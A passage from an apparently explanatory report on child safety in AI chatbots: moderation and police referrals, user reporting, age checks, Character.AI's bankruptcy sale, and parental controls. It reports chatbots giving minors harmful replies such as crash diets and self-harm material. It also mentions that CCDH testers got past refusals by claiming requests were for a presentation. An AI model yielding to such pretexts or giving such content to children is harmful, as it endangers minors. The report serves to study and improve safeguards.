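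Companies already run software over users' conversations. Human review adds a reader for the small share that look dangerous, and the intrusion is easier to justify when someone's life may be at risk. It also matters what a company uses privacy to defend. OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law to keep the attacker's chats sealed, but the judge noted that nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest and that its government wanted the chats released. OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, The Canadian Press reported in October 2026. Users' privacy is a good reason to limit who reads a chat, but it doesn't justify withholding how many chats reviewers read or how often their referrals are mistaken, because those figures identify nobody.

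False alarms are the harder problem. Suppose that 100,000 users a year write about violence in a way that worries a reviewer, and that ten of them will attack someone. If reviewers refer nine of those ten to the police and wrongly refer only 1% of the others, the police will receive about 1,000 mistaken referrals along with the nine correct ones. These numbers are invented, but real attackers are so rare that even careful reviewers would mostly refer people who were never going to hurt anyone.

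Some of those 1,000 visits would do good, since a teenager who writes about killing classmates may need help even if he would never do it. Others would do harm, because armed officers can frighten a child already in crisis, and his family may punish him for bringing them to the door. Axios reported that OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to police, but the harm a visit can do is another good reason. A crisis service, or a parent who is not the cause of the danger, is usually a better first contact for a suicidal child than the police.

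David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, raised a different objection, that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for missing them (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). He wants national rules. Taylor Owen, a McGill University professor who advises the Canadian government on online safety, said that using the threat of regulation to make companies regulate themselves was the wrong approach.

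Eby has the stronger case. A company may never hear about the consequences of referring too few people to the police, and the burden of referring too many falls on the police and the families they visit. A legal standard would apply the same test to OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI and could require them to publish their results, though it would not make reviewers better at predicting violence. Lawmakers would still have to choose between missing more attackers and sending police on more mistaken visits. For now, the Tumbler Ridge case suggests a modest improvement that needs no new law. When several reviewers believe a threat is real, the company could consult an independent expert before its leaders overrule them.

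OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, beginning in early 2027 with data for July to December 2026. It will cover how well the safeguards work and include anonymised examples. As Rijo notes, OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans, so the report may not settle much of this dispute.

### What the work does to moderators

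More human review also means that more people spend their days reading about abuse and suicide. The best-known evidence from an AI company concerns workers who labelled text to train a safety filter, not staff who review live chats. *Time* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing firm Sama, whose workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm. Workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four workers *Time* interviewed described lasting psychological harm, and one had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage about a child.

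Four interviews are too few to show how common such harm is, but there is more evidence from social media, where moderators see images and videos as well as text. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a psychiatrist in Kenya had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content for the same outsourcing firm. They were not a random sample, because they were taking part in a lawsuit against the firm and Facebook's owner, Meta. The diagnoses therefore can't show what share of all moderators fall ill, but their number makes it hard to dismiss the harm as a few isolated cases.

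Reviewing chatbot conversations may be easier than moderating social media in some ways, because most of the material is text, but harder in others. A social media moderator often sees a single post and moves on, but a reviewer judging whether a child is in danger needs to read the child's own account, sometimes over weeks of messages, and may never learn what happened to her. A reviewer who dismissed a flag could also find out from the news that the danger was real, as OpenAI's staff did in February 2026.

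Software can reduce the amount of material that reviewers have to look at, but it does not always remove the most disturbing content. In early tests, OpenAI's new image tool roughly halved the number of flagged images, but none of the images it removed were abusive, so reviewers would still see every abusive image they saw before. Companies can limit the harm to reviewers by blurring images, rotating staff between tasks and paying for counselling.

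Small teams have less room for these measures. If Character.AI moved four of its 16 moderators to easier work for a week, it would lose a quarter of its capacity. Eleven of the 16 were contractors, who may also have less access to counselling than employees. eSafety's published findings give the number of moderators but not the support they received. OpenAI's April description covers its reviewers' training and confidentiality duties and doesn't mention their welfare. The EU's reporting templates include a question about the training and assistance companies give their moderators, so the completed reports are one of the few places where an outsider could check what support moderators get.

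## User reporting

Users can report a harmful reply, character or message. How much a report helps depends largely on what the user reports. A company can remove a public character for everyone, but by the time a user reports a reply, a child may already have read it.

### Reporting a ChatGPT reply

Suppose ChatGPT gives a 14-year-old boy a crash diet. According to OpenAI, he can report the reply from inside the chat:

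1. He taps the thumbs-down icon under the reply.
2. He taps "Select an issue".
3. He chooses "Safety or Legal concern".
4. He follows the prompts and submits the report.

A child can easily overlook the first step in reporting a reply, clicking the thumbs-down button, because it looks like a way to complain about a poor answer. The child, or a parent who has seen the reply, can also use a web form. OpenAI's form has a field for the type of problem, such as "Violence and self-harm", and a more specific category, such as "Eating disorders". Such forms can be hard for a child to complete. *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*, from the French AI company Mistral, describes a form that requires a link to the content and usually the reporter's name and email address. The form also has fields for describing the content and explaining why it breaks the law or the rules.

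OpenAI says that automated systems and a trained team review user reports. According to its EU report for 2024, it first compares the reported content with its own rules. If the content breaks none of them but the user alleges that it is illegal, OpenAI then checks it against the law. Users don't have to pick the right category, because OpenAI acts on whatever violation it finds. If it finds no violation, it closes the report without action.

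OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the actions that can follow a report, including warnings, account restrictions, blocked search results and limits on sharing. Nearly all of them affect a user or something that other people can see. They don't suit a report about the crash diet, because ChatGPT wrote it and the only account involved is the boy's. The useful response would be to correct the model or its filters. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* promises to help prevent harmful replies from reaching other users but doesn't explain how.

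OpenAI's general policy is to tell people who file reports "as appropriate" whether it took enforcement action. For the UK, OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing a report, or longer if the report is complex. OpenAI will follow up only if it needs more information or has some to share. A boy in Manchester who hears nothing therefore can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem, rejected his report or hasn't read it yet.

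### Reporting on companion apps

Companion apps also include characters written by other users. On Chai, users can report a character or a single message inside the app, and the character's creator won't know who reported it, according to CHAI's *Safety Center*. This anonymity matters if the creator is a classmate. Australian users who think Chai has not resolved a serious problem can complain to eSafety.

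Character.AI lets users report characters for a range of reasons and encourages them to give specific examples, according to *What is Character AI?* by Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation. The service also has group chats with other people, so some complaints concern a human user. eSafety's *Character.AI* links to the company's instructions for reporting abuse and removing someone from a group.

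The company can respond differently to each kind of report.

| What the user reports | Who wrote it | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| A reply in a private chat | The model | Adjust the filters, retrain the model or change its instructions |
| A public character | Another user | Remove or hide the character, or ban its creator |
| A message from another person | That person | Warn, suspend or ban the sender, or contact the police |

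Children can't always tell what they should report. If a character turns sexual, its creator may have written it that way, or the model may have drifted there during a long chat. The child sees only the conversation, so it would be safer for the company to accept the report either way and work out the cause itself.

Some services make one kind of report much easier than another. The character chat site JanitorAI has a report button on each character's page but none for comments. JanitorAI's *How To Report* tells people to report comments by email or through a support chatbot, where they have to enter the comment's web address. Players of the game Fortnite can report something an AI character said by choosing "Conversational AI" in the report menu, and the report goes to staff for review, according to Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?*.

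A report button doesn't guarantee that anyone will investigate. Tappytoon, a digital comics service with a character chat, puts a report icon next to each message. But in *How can I report a message in the Character Chat?*, the company promises only to take the feedback into account to improve the service.

### Twenty reports and one response

In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested what happens when a child reports ChatGPT. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers used an account for Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin, to hold two conversations with ChatGPT on 16 September. One was about self-harm and suicide, and the other was about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not answer readily, the researchers sometimes added that the request was for a presentation.

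The next day they reported the 20 most harmful replies one by one through OpenAI's web form. They then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI sent one response, on 24 September, and it didn't identify the report it was answering. According to CCDH, it also didn't address the harmful replies or offer any next step.

The test shows that a child can report serious material and get almost no response. It doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the other 19 reports, because CCDH could see the inbox but not what the company did internally. Staff might have read every report and passed the reported replies to the people who train the model. They might also have treated 20 reports from one account on one day as a single case, which would explain why there was only one response but not why it was so vague.

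CCDH's researchers sent only twenty reports, all from one account, so their results can't show how often OpenAI responds in general. They used only the web form, and the thumbs-down route might work better. They stopped looking for answers after two weeks, which is about the same as the 10 business days that OpenAI now allows itself for reviews in the UK, so some answers could have arrived later.

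OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the findings, which came out as the European Commission was deciding whether to put ChatGPT under stricter rules, according to Brandstätter (2025) in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*. Under the UK policy described above, reports in a repeat of the test could again go unanswered without OpenAI breaking any promise. OpenAI could improve the policy at little cost by sending an automatic confirmation with a reference number. Mimi would then know that her report had arrived, and a later message could use the number to identify the reply it concerned.

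### How many reports the companion services confirmed

eSafety required the four companion services it questioned to state how many reports from July to September 2025 they had confirmed as breaches of their own terms. The table gives eSafety's worldwide figures. CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.

| Service | Pornography | CSEA | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
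| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 |
| Chub AI | Not in its terms | 47 | Not in its terms |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Character.AI's 5,333 confirmed reports come to about 58 a day. Over the three months, that is roughly one for every 3,750 of its approximately 20 million monthly users. This low rate would be a good sign if users reported most of the harmful content they saw, but the count doesn't show whether they did.

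A low count of confirmed reports can have at least three causes. The table below uses invented figures for three apps that each have 10 confirmed reports.

| App | Harmful replies | Share that users report | Share of those reports the company confirms | Confirmed reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| B | 10,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 10 |
| C | 10,000 | 20% | 0.5% | 10 |

An app may have few confirmed reports of harm because little harm occurs, because users rarely report it, or because the company wrongly dismisses nearly every report. To detect wrongful dismissals, a regulator would need to know the total number of reports and check a sample of the rejected ones. To distinguish little harm from underreporting, it would need an independent estimate of how often harmful replies occur, for instance from tests with simulated child accounts. eSafety's published findings give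 only the confirmed reports.

The number of confirmed reports also depends on the company's rules, and a company could lower its figures by deleting a rule. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography or specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm, so there was no clear rule for confirming a user's report of either.

All 47 of Chub AI's confirmed CSEA reports concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, which are organisations or individuals with recognised expertise in harmful content. Ordinary users may still have seen illegal material, but people who go to a service for such material have no reason to report it. Outside experts can't see what happens in private chats.

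The mix of reports also differs widely between the two larger services. Character.AI confirmed about two pornography reports for each CSEA report, while Chai confirmed 63 for each. The gap could come from differences in how their users behaved or in how each company sorts its reports. One company might classify a sexual roleplay with a character who seems about 16 as pornography, while another might classify it as CSEA.

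Both companies told eSafety that when users reported images of CSEA, self-harm or pornography, they removed the content and banned the relevant account. Chai has since upgraded its reporting system. Neither company said how long it took to act, which matters a great deal if a child is still talking to the character.

### Why children seldom report a private chat

Suppose one in a hundred people who see something harmful reports it. If 5,000 people open a public character with an abusive greeting, the company will get about 50 reports about the same character, and staff will quickly notice the pattern. If one girl gets an abusive reply in a private chat, there is a 99% chance that nobody reports it. If 5,000 users each got such a reply, the company would also receive about 50 reports, but each would concern a different conversation, so the common cause would be harder to spot.

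Some children are also unlikely to report a harmful reply because they want it. The girl in the earlier example might welcome tips for hiding skipped lunches, and a boy who wants a sexual roleplay to continue is just as unlikely to stop and report it.

Other children may fear the consequences of reporting. When Character.AI removes a character for breaking the rules, users lose access to their chats with it, according to Internet Matters. A lonely child could lose months of conversation with something she regards as a friend. Her parents may also find it harder to learn what the character wrote. Chai now admits only adults, so a 15-year-old who complains there draws attention to an account she isn't supposed to have. Chai promises to keep her anonymous to the character's creator, but that promise doesn't extend to its own staff.

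OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by sending clearly unfounded reports. A company needs some protection against floods of false complaints, but a 13-year-old who isn't sure whether a reply broke the rules could read the warning as a reason not to report it.

Surveys suggest that most young people don't report harmful content even on social media, where they have less to lose by reporting it. In research published in June 2022 by the British regulator Ofcom, 67% of people aged 13 to 24 had come across potentially harmful content online, but only 17% reported it when they saw it. The most common reason for not reporting was that they saw no need to do anything (29%), while 21% did not know what to do or whom to tell. Some of this content was just bad language, so ignoring it was often sensible. The figures also include young adults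 and date from before most children had used a chatbot.

The closest evidence on user reporting in AI services is about whether children tell the chatbot itself when it makes them feel bad. In eSafety's Australian survey, 47% of the children who had used an assistant or companion said it had made them feel something negative, such as upset, confused or unsafe. Of these children, 4% told the chatbot so every time, 6% most of the time and 35% some of the time. The rest, more than half, rarely or never told it, or gave no answer.

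Formal reports are probably even rarer than complaints made to the chatbot itself, which take only one sentence in a window that is already open. Some children may also think they have reported a problem when they type "that was a horrible thing to say", but nobody at the company may ever see the message unless a classifier flags it. A service could respond to such messages by offering to send a report, so that the child doesn't have to look for the right button.

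Even a child who reports a harmful reply right away has already read it. Ten business days may be a reasonable time to review a character's profile picture, but it is far too long if a reply encouraged a boy to hurt himself that night. A report is also no substitute for a crisis line or an adult who can help immediately.

### What EU law and the app stores require

Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information provided by their users, to give anyone an easy electronic way to report content they consider illegal. If the reporter gives contact details, the service must confirm receipt. It must then decide in a timely, diligent and objective way, and tell the reporter without undue delay what it decided and how to challenge the decision. Reporters normally have to give a name and email address, except when reporting sexual offences against children.

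OpenAI provides a form for these reports, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. If Article 16 covered all of Mimi's reports, she should have received 20 confirmations and, later, 20 decisions. But the article concerns illegal content, and a 500-calorie diet plan may not be illegal, even though it is dangerous for a 13-year-old. It is also unclear whether a private reply counts as information provided by a user, because ChatGPT wrote it. A shared conversation or a public GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has customised) fits the definition much better. CCDH's result is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI communicated poorly than that it broke the law.

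Large social platforms also struggle with the duty to notify reporters promptly and explain how they can challenge a decision. The accounting firm KPMG compared the independent audits that the act requires of the largest services in 2024 and 2025. This duty had the most failures, with a negative opinion in 43% of the audit reports. ChatGPT will face such audits too, now that it falls under the act's strictest rules. An auditor could check what happened inside OpenAI after a report, which CCDH could not do. OpenAI must also assess and reduce the service's wider risks, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

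The act also requires companies to publish how many reports they receive and how quickly they act on them, but the published times can mislead. For a broad category such as the protection of minors, OpenAI takes the median time for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory contains. If three subcategories had medians of 1, 3 and 300 hours, the published figure would be 3 hours, even with nearly all the reports in the slowest subcategory.

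Google requires apps on its Play store that generate content with AI, including chatbots, to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. Google says developers should use these reports to improve their filters and moderation. The rule does not require developers to reply to users who report content.

Google's *User Generated Content* requires an in-app system for reporting and blocking when users publish characters or other material. Google also tells developers to label both functions clearly and act on reports promptly. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) require apps with user-generated content to let users report offensive material and to respond promptly. Apple's rule is for material that users post, so it covers a public character more clearly than a reply from the app's own model.

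An app store can remove an app that breaks its rules, which is a serious threat to a small companion service that depends on downloads. But a reviewer can check for a report button much more easily than they can check whether anyone reads the reports. The store's rules also don't cover services that children open in a web browser.

### Where reports work well

User reports are most useful against public characters, because anyone can find a harmful one and removing it protects every user. In 2024 an investigation found Character.AI chatbots imitating two British teenagers: Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16, and Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14. According to Internet Matters, the company deleted the chatbots once it learned of them. A person who recognises the name sees the harm immediately, but a classifier could easily miss it because the character's greeting may be polite.

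Users can also report a search result when ChatGPT relies on a harmful or unreliable website. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on the site in later replies. Reports about other people can be just as effective, because the company can ban whoever sent the reported content.

Reports can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. If several children complain that a chatbot discouraged them from seeing their friends, staff can write a new rule or label new examples for a classifier, though too late to protect the children who complained. This is the best argument for making private replies easy to report, even though few children will report them.

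Removing one character doesn't stop somebody from publishing another like it. Internet Matters found characters on Character.AI based on the sex offenders Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. Users under 18 can no longer chat with them but can still read their opening messages, some of which describe disturbing scenes. Whenever the company confirms a report, it could search its whole catalogue for similar characters before a child finds them.

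## Age checks

A service can apply its protections for minors only if it knows, or guesses, that the user is a minor. A 13-year-old who registers on ChatGPT as an adult gets adult settings. If an age check misses a third of the children on a service, those children get none of the protections that depend on it.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it planned to allow erotica for verified adults. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* argues that the plan makes reliable age checks for chatbots urgent.

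### Five ways to check an age

Every age-check method can wrongly classify a child as an adult, which leaves the child unprotected, or an adult as a child, which restricts the adult.

| Method | What it needs | Why a child may pass as an adult | Why an adult may count as a child | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated birth date | An honest answer | The child enters an earlier year | The adult mistypes the year | Very low |
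| App-store rating | A store that knows the user's age and enforces the rating | The store account belongs to a parent, or the child uses the website | The adult's store account has the wrong age | Low, if the store already has the age |
| Age prediction | A record of how the account is used | The account is new, or the child uses it as an adult would | The adult writes about school a lot, as a teacher might | Software analyses everyone's habits |
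| Face estimation | A camera and a live selfie | The child looks older | The adult looks younger | A company handles an image of the user's face |
| Identity document | A valid document, often with a selfie | The child borrows a document | The adult has no accepted document | A company handles an official record of the user's identity |

Asking for a birth date stops only children who answer honestly. eSafety calls relying on this method alone "both flawed and inadequate". App-store age ratings were not much better in 2025, because Apple's age check applied only when someone had turned on parental controls.

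Face estimation, like a classifier, uses a threshold. Suppose a program's estimates are often wrong by three years (an invented figure). If the threshold is 18, a 16-year-old estimated to be 19 gets adult settings. Raising the threshold to 21 would prevent this, but many real 19-year-olds would then have to show a document.

An identity document gives an exact date of birth, and comparing its photo with a selfie makes it harder to use someone else's. But document checks don't help much with ChatGPT's minimum age of 13, because many children that age have no photo ID. Estimating age from a face doesn't help much either, since a 12-year-old and a 13-year-old can look alike.

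### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The system considers the user's stated age as well as the topics, hours and patterns of use described earlier. OpenAI promised that when it was unsure of someone's age, it would "default to a safer experience".

When the system decides that an adult's account may belong to a minor, the following happens, according to OpenAI:

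1. ChatGPT turns on teen mode and notifies the user by email and in the app. The account stays open.
2. A user who is 18 or older can ask for a check by Persona, an outside identity-verification company.
3. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.
4. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and stops predicting the account's age.

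Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image.

In this arrangement, the stricter check falls mostly on adults. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* describes the selfie check as an appeals process. A child whom the system mistakes for an adult has no reason to appeal and may never have to show a face or a document. A child who borrows an account that a parent has verified also gets adult settings, and the system makes no further age predictions that could correct this.

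The system also uses 18 as its cutoff. OpenAI's description doesn't cover what happens to a 10-year-old who registered as an adult. Unless OpenAI closes the account, the best outcome for that child is to be placed in a mode designed for teenagers.

### How often the prediction is wrong

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. Briefly's *Details emerge about OpenAI's adult mode*, a repost of a news article, reported that the system mistook minors for adults 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported the opposite error, with adults being placed in teen mode, but gave no rate. It said some of them saw the check needed to get out as an invasion of privacy.

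The 12% miss rate means little without the rate at which the system wrongly flags adults, because a system that put everyone in teen mode would never miss a child. Suppose 100 million accounts are registered to adults, but 5 million of them belong to minors. Suppose the system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. All these numbers except the 12% are invented.

| | Really minors | Really adults |
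|---|---|---|
| Moved to teen mode | 4.4 million | 4.75 million |
| Left with adult settings | 600,000 | 90.25 million |

More than half of the accounts in teen mode would belong to adults, and 600,000 minors would still have adult settings. OpenAI could catch more of those minors by lowering its threshold, but it would then have to ask more adults for a selfie. Lowering it is probably right for a chatbot, because adults wrongly put in teen mode can appeal, while minors who have adult settings may prefer to keep them.

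### A thousand prompts from adult accounts

Common Sense Media tested the prediction on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing their parents' permission or a lift. In some prompts, they said outright that they were 13.

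None of the accounts switched to teen mode, and ChatGPT never asked for proof of age, although its replies acknowledged that the user was a minor and gave the correct age. Common Sense Media warns that a parent who sees such a reply could assume the teen protections are on.

This test can't show what share of real children the system misses. The result does look hard to reconcile with a 12% miss rate. If the system missed 12% of minors and judged each account independently, it would miss three out of three only about once in 580 tries. But the test accounts differed from those of most real teenagers, because the system had only seven days of history and the testers were adults imitating children. The prediction might have worked after a month, and OpenAI hasn't published how long it normally takes.

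The evidence is much stronger about the first week, when a child who has just lied about her age may have no extra protection. It also shows that telling ChatGPT "I'm 13" isn't enough, because the account kept its adult settings. The account being new doesn't excuse this failure, since the model had plainly registered the statement. The failure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to choose the safer experience when in doubt.

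OpenAI has some reason not to reclassify an account over one sentence, since a novelist may be writing dialogue or a father may be typing a question for his daughter. But it could immediately apply the teen rules to the rest of that conversation, with very little loss to a novelist, and decide about the account later.

OpenAI's objection about the timing of parental controls doesn't rebut this finding, since age prediction works without a linked parent. Parents can check which settings apply under "Age" in the account settings, where ChatGPT shows whether it treats the user as under 18.

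### What the companion services did

Companion services had weaker checks. On 30 September 2025, none of the four services that eSafety questioned had robust age assurance. They relied on the ages users gave, app-store ratings or both. In eSafety's survey, 5% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI assistant or companion meant for adults, including 2% who had used an adult companion app.

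The regulator also asked what each service did on discovering a user below its minimum age, and later recorded what had changed in Australia.

| Service | Action against underage users, July to September 2025 | Later change in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Permanent ban or suspension | Age checks and no open-ended chat for under-18s, from early 2026 |
| Chai | None | No free access, as of 8 March 2026 |
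| Chub AI | Permanent ban or suspension | Withdrew from the country |
| Nomi | Permanent ban or suspension | Committed to further age checks |

A promise to ban underage users is worth little if the company rarely finds out who they are. Chai didn't even make that promise.

Its later paywall does not verify age either, because a teenager with a bank card may well be able to subscribe. The paywall probably still keeps out many younger children, and a parent may notice the charge.

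Users can get round Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia, even though it looks like the most complete solution, because a country block relies on the user's internet address, which software such as a VPN can disguise. Before it withdrew, Chub AI had blocked explicit characters in Australia, but users who searched for some of them saw a message that ended, "Please use a VPN". That earlier block was not a serious attempt to keep anyone out, since the company told users how to get round it.

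### The rules in Australia since March 2026

Most of Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect on 9 March 2026, a day after the date Chai gave for its paywall. They cover eight parts of the online industry, including AI companions and app stores, and require companies to keep children away from pornography, high-impact violence and material about self-harm, suicide and disordered eating.

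Whether a service must check ages depends on its risk. According to eSafety's summary, a service must use age assurance on its highest-risk features, so that only adults can use those that could generate material such as pornography. A medium-risk service does not need age assurance if it has extra protections to stop children from generating such material. An assistant that reliably refuses sexual roleplay might therefore not need to check ages, while a companion app that offers it would.

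This is a sensible way to limit the loss of privacy, because most people who want help with a spreadsheet don't have to show their face. But it makes the law's protection of children depend on how well the other guardrails work. If an assistant's filters fail more often than the provider assumed in its risk assessment, children get the harmful replies with no age check in place.

App stores had until 9 September 2026 to assess their risks and work out their duties, which include age assurance for apps rated R18+, Australia's adults-only rating. Earlier, in February, Apple announced tighter checks for downloading these apps. eSafety is now enforcing the codes, and courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach.

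US federal law requires online services that are aimed at children under 13, or that know they have users that young, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting those children's personal information. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI failed to do so, according to Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. OpenAI's terms require parental permission for everyone under 18, but Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT doesn't verify this permission at signup.

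### Character.AI's ban on chats with minors

In 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a step it called "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Removing the chats protects children better than filtering them, provided the company can tell who is under 18.

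Reactions differed on how much this would achieve. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing the company, called it a step in the right direction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, compared the voluntary age check to self-regulation by film and video-game companies. The comparison is limited because cinema staff can look at the customer.

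The Kentucky Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges in its lawsuit against the company that the limit applies only to users who say they are under 18. If so, the ban mainly affected children who told the truth about their age. The company may have improved its checks since Kentucky filed the complaint in January 2026.

There seems to be no public, independent test of whether minors stayed out. The Australian survey is only weak evidence. In February and early March 2026, 4% of children had used an AI companion in the previous four weeks, and 8% had ever used one. Some of the 4% may have used other apps, and the four weeks may have included days before Character.AI closed its chats in Australia. Adults could easily run a better test by registering simulated child accounts with false birth dates, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT, and recording how long they could keep chatting.

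### What the bankruptcy sale means for minors' accounts

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, including users' chats. The California Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The figure doesn't show how many of these children were still using the service.

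Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data included location-related details and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged, and that the proposed agreement didn't restrict what the buyer could do with it. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a judge made the company reveal who was behind the bidder, and that it named the investment firm Octave Advisors.

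Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it will keep the service running and receive adult users' accounts and chat histories, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around 31 December.

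This is a concession to the attorneys general, who had asked the court to exclude at least the children's conversations. How well it protects children depends again on the age check. If Character.AI identifies minors by the age on the account, the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as 20 will go to the buyer along with the adults' chats. So might those of a user who wrote them at 15 and has since turned 18, because the company's announcement refers only to the accounts of under-18 users, while the states' objection covers chats written by minors. The announcement also leaves unclear whether Character.AI will delete the accounts it holds back.

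The chats may also survive in Character.AI's models, which are part of the sale. The company told eSafety that it used conversations to fine-tune them. Jones points out that a model can retain personal information from its training data, so deleting a child's chats doesn't necessarily remove them from the model. The attorneys general asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale as well. In a 2022 precedent, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy data collected from children under 13 and any models built with it. A similar order against Character.AI could remove much of what the buyer is paying for, so there is good reason to settle the question before the sale closes.

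## Parental controls and alerts

ChatGPT can alert a parent about what a teenager writes only if the two have linked their accounts, which also lets the parent change some settings. An age check that correctly puts the teenager in teen mode does not set up alerts by itself.

### Linking accounts on ChatGPT

A parent enters the teenager's email address or phone number in the settings, and the teenager accepts the invitation. The teenager can also invite the parent. According to OpenAI, a parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. If the parents live apart, the one without the link can't change settings or receive alerts.

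The linked parent controls these settings, and the teenager can't change them while the link lasts.

| Setting | What it does | At first |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet Hours | Blocks ChatGPT at times the parent chooses | Off |
| Study Hours | Starts most new chats in the tutoring mode at chosen times | Off |
| Study mode | Starts most new chats in the tutoring mode at any time | Off |
| Reduce sensitive content | Adds filters for graphic content, roleplay and similar material | On |
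| Memory | Lets ChatGPT use notes from earlier chats | On in most regions |
| Voice and image generation | Two separate switches for these features | On |
| Health | Lets the teenager connect health data | On where available |
| Web access for ChatGPT Work | Two switches for the part of ChatGPT that runs code and browses websites | On |
| Improve the model | Lets OpenAI use the teenager's chats to improve its models | On |

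A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing else gains little more than the alerts, because the three settings that limit or redirect use are off by default. Linking can also weaken protection, because it may let a parent turn off the sensitive-content filter, which a teenager can't do alone.

The defaults also change. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an earlier version of the same help article, listed "Improve the model" as off by default. Parents who read that version should check the setting itself.

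### How an alert reaches a parent

When software flags a possible case of self-harm, trained reviewers check it for signs of acute distress before OpenAI alerts the parent. The alert includes links to sources of help. OpenAI aims to send it within an hour, according to Common Sense Media. Since September 2026 the alerts have also covered disordered eating, though only in ordinary chats and not in ChatGPT Work.

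Concerns about violence may go through a different review process. OpenAI tells parents when an account is permanently closed, and is gradually starting to tell them when ChatGPT ends a chat or suspends the account over a serious concern about violence. A July 2026 note in *Introducing parental controls* describes the violence alerts as narrow and not meant for fiction, gaming or general anger.

### Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI

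Google and Meta differ in which safeguards they handle themselves and which they leave to parents. The table covers Gemini accounts that parents supervise through Google's Family Link app, and Meta AI accounts under Meta's parental supervision.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a parent can limit | Hours and single features | Access to the whole app | App time and the range of topics |
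| What a parent sees of the chats | Nothing | Nothing | Up to 10 topics from the last seven days |
| Alerts | Self-harm, disordered eating, some violence | None as of early November 2026 | Suicide and self-harm |

A child under 13 can't use Gemini with a supervised account until a parent turns it on, and the parent gets an email when the child first uses it. Google warns parents that its filters for minors are "not perfect". Parents can only turn Gemini on or off, as Oberoi (2026) points out in *Google could soon let you put your kids' Gemini chats on a timer*, though Google seems to be working on daily time limits. It also appears to be building self-harm alerts, according to Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*. *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) describes an assistant that Google introduced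 on 1 December, which lets parents change Family Link settings by asking.

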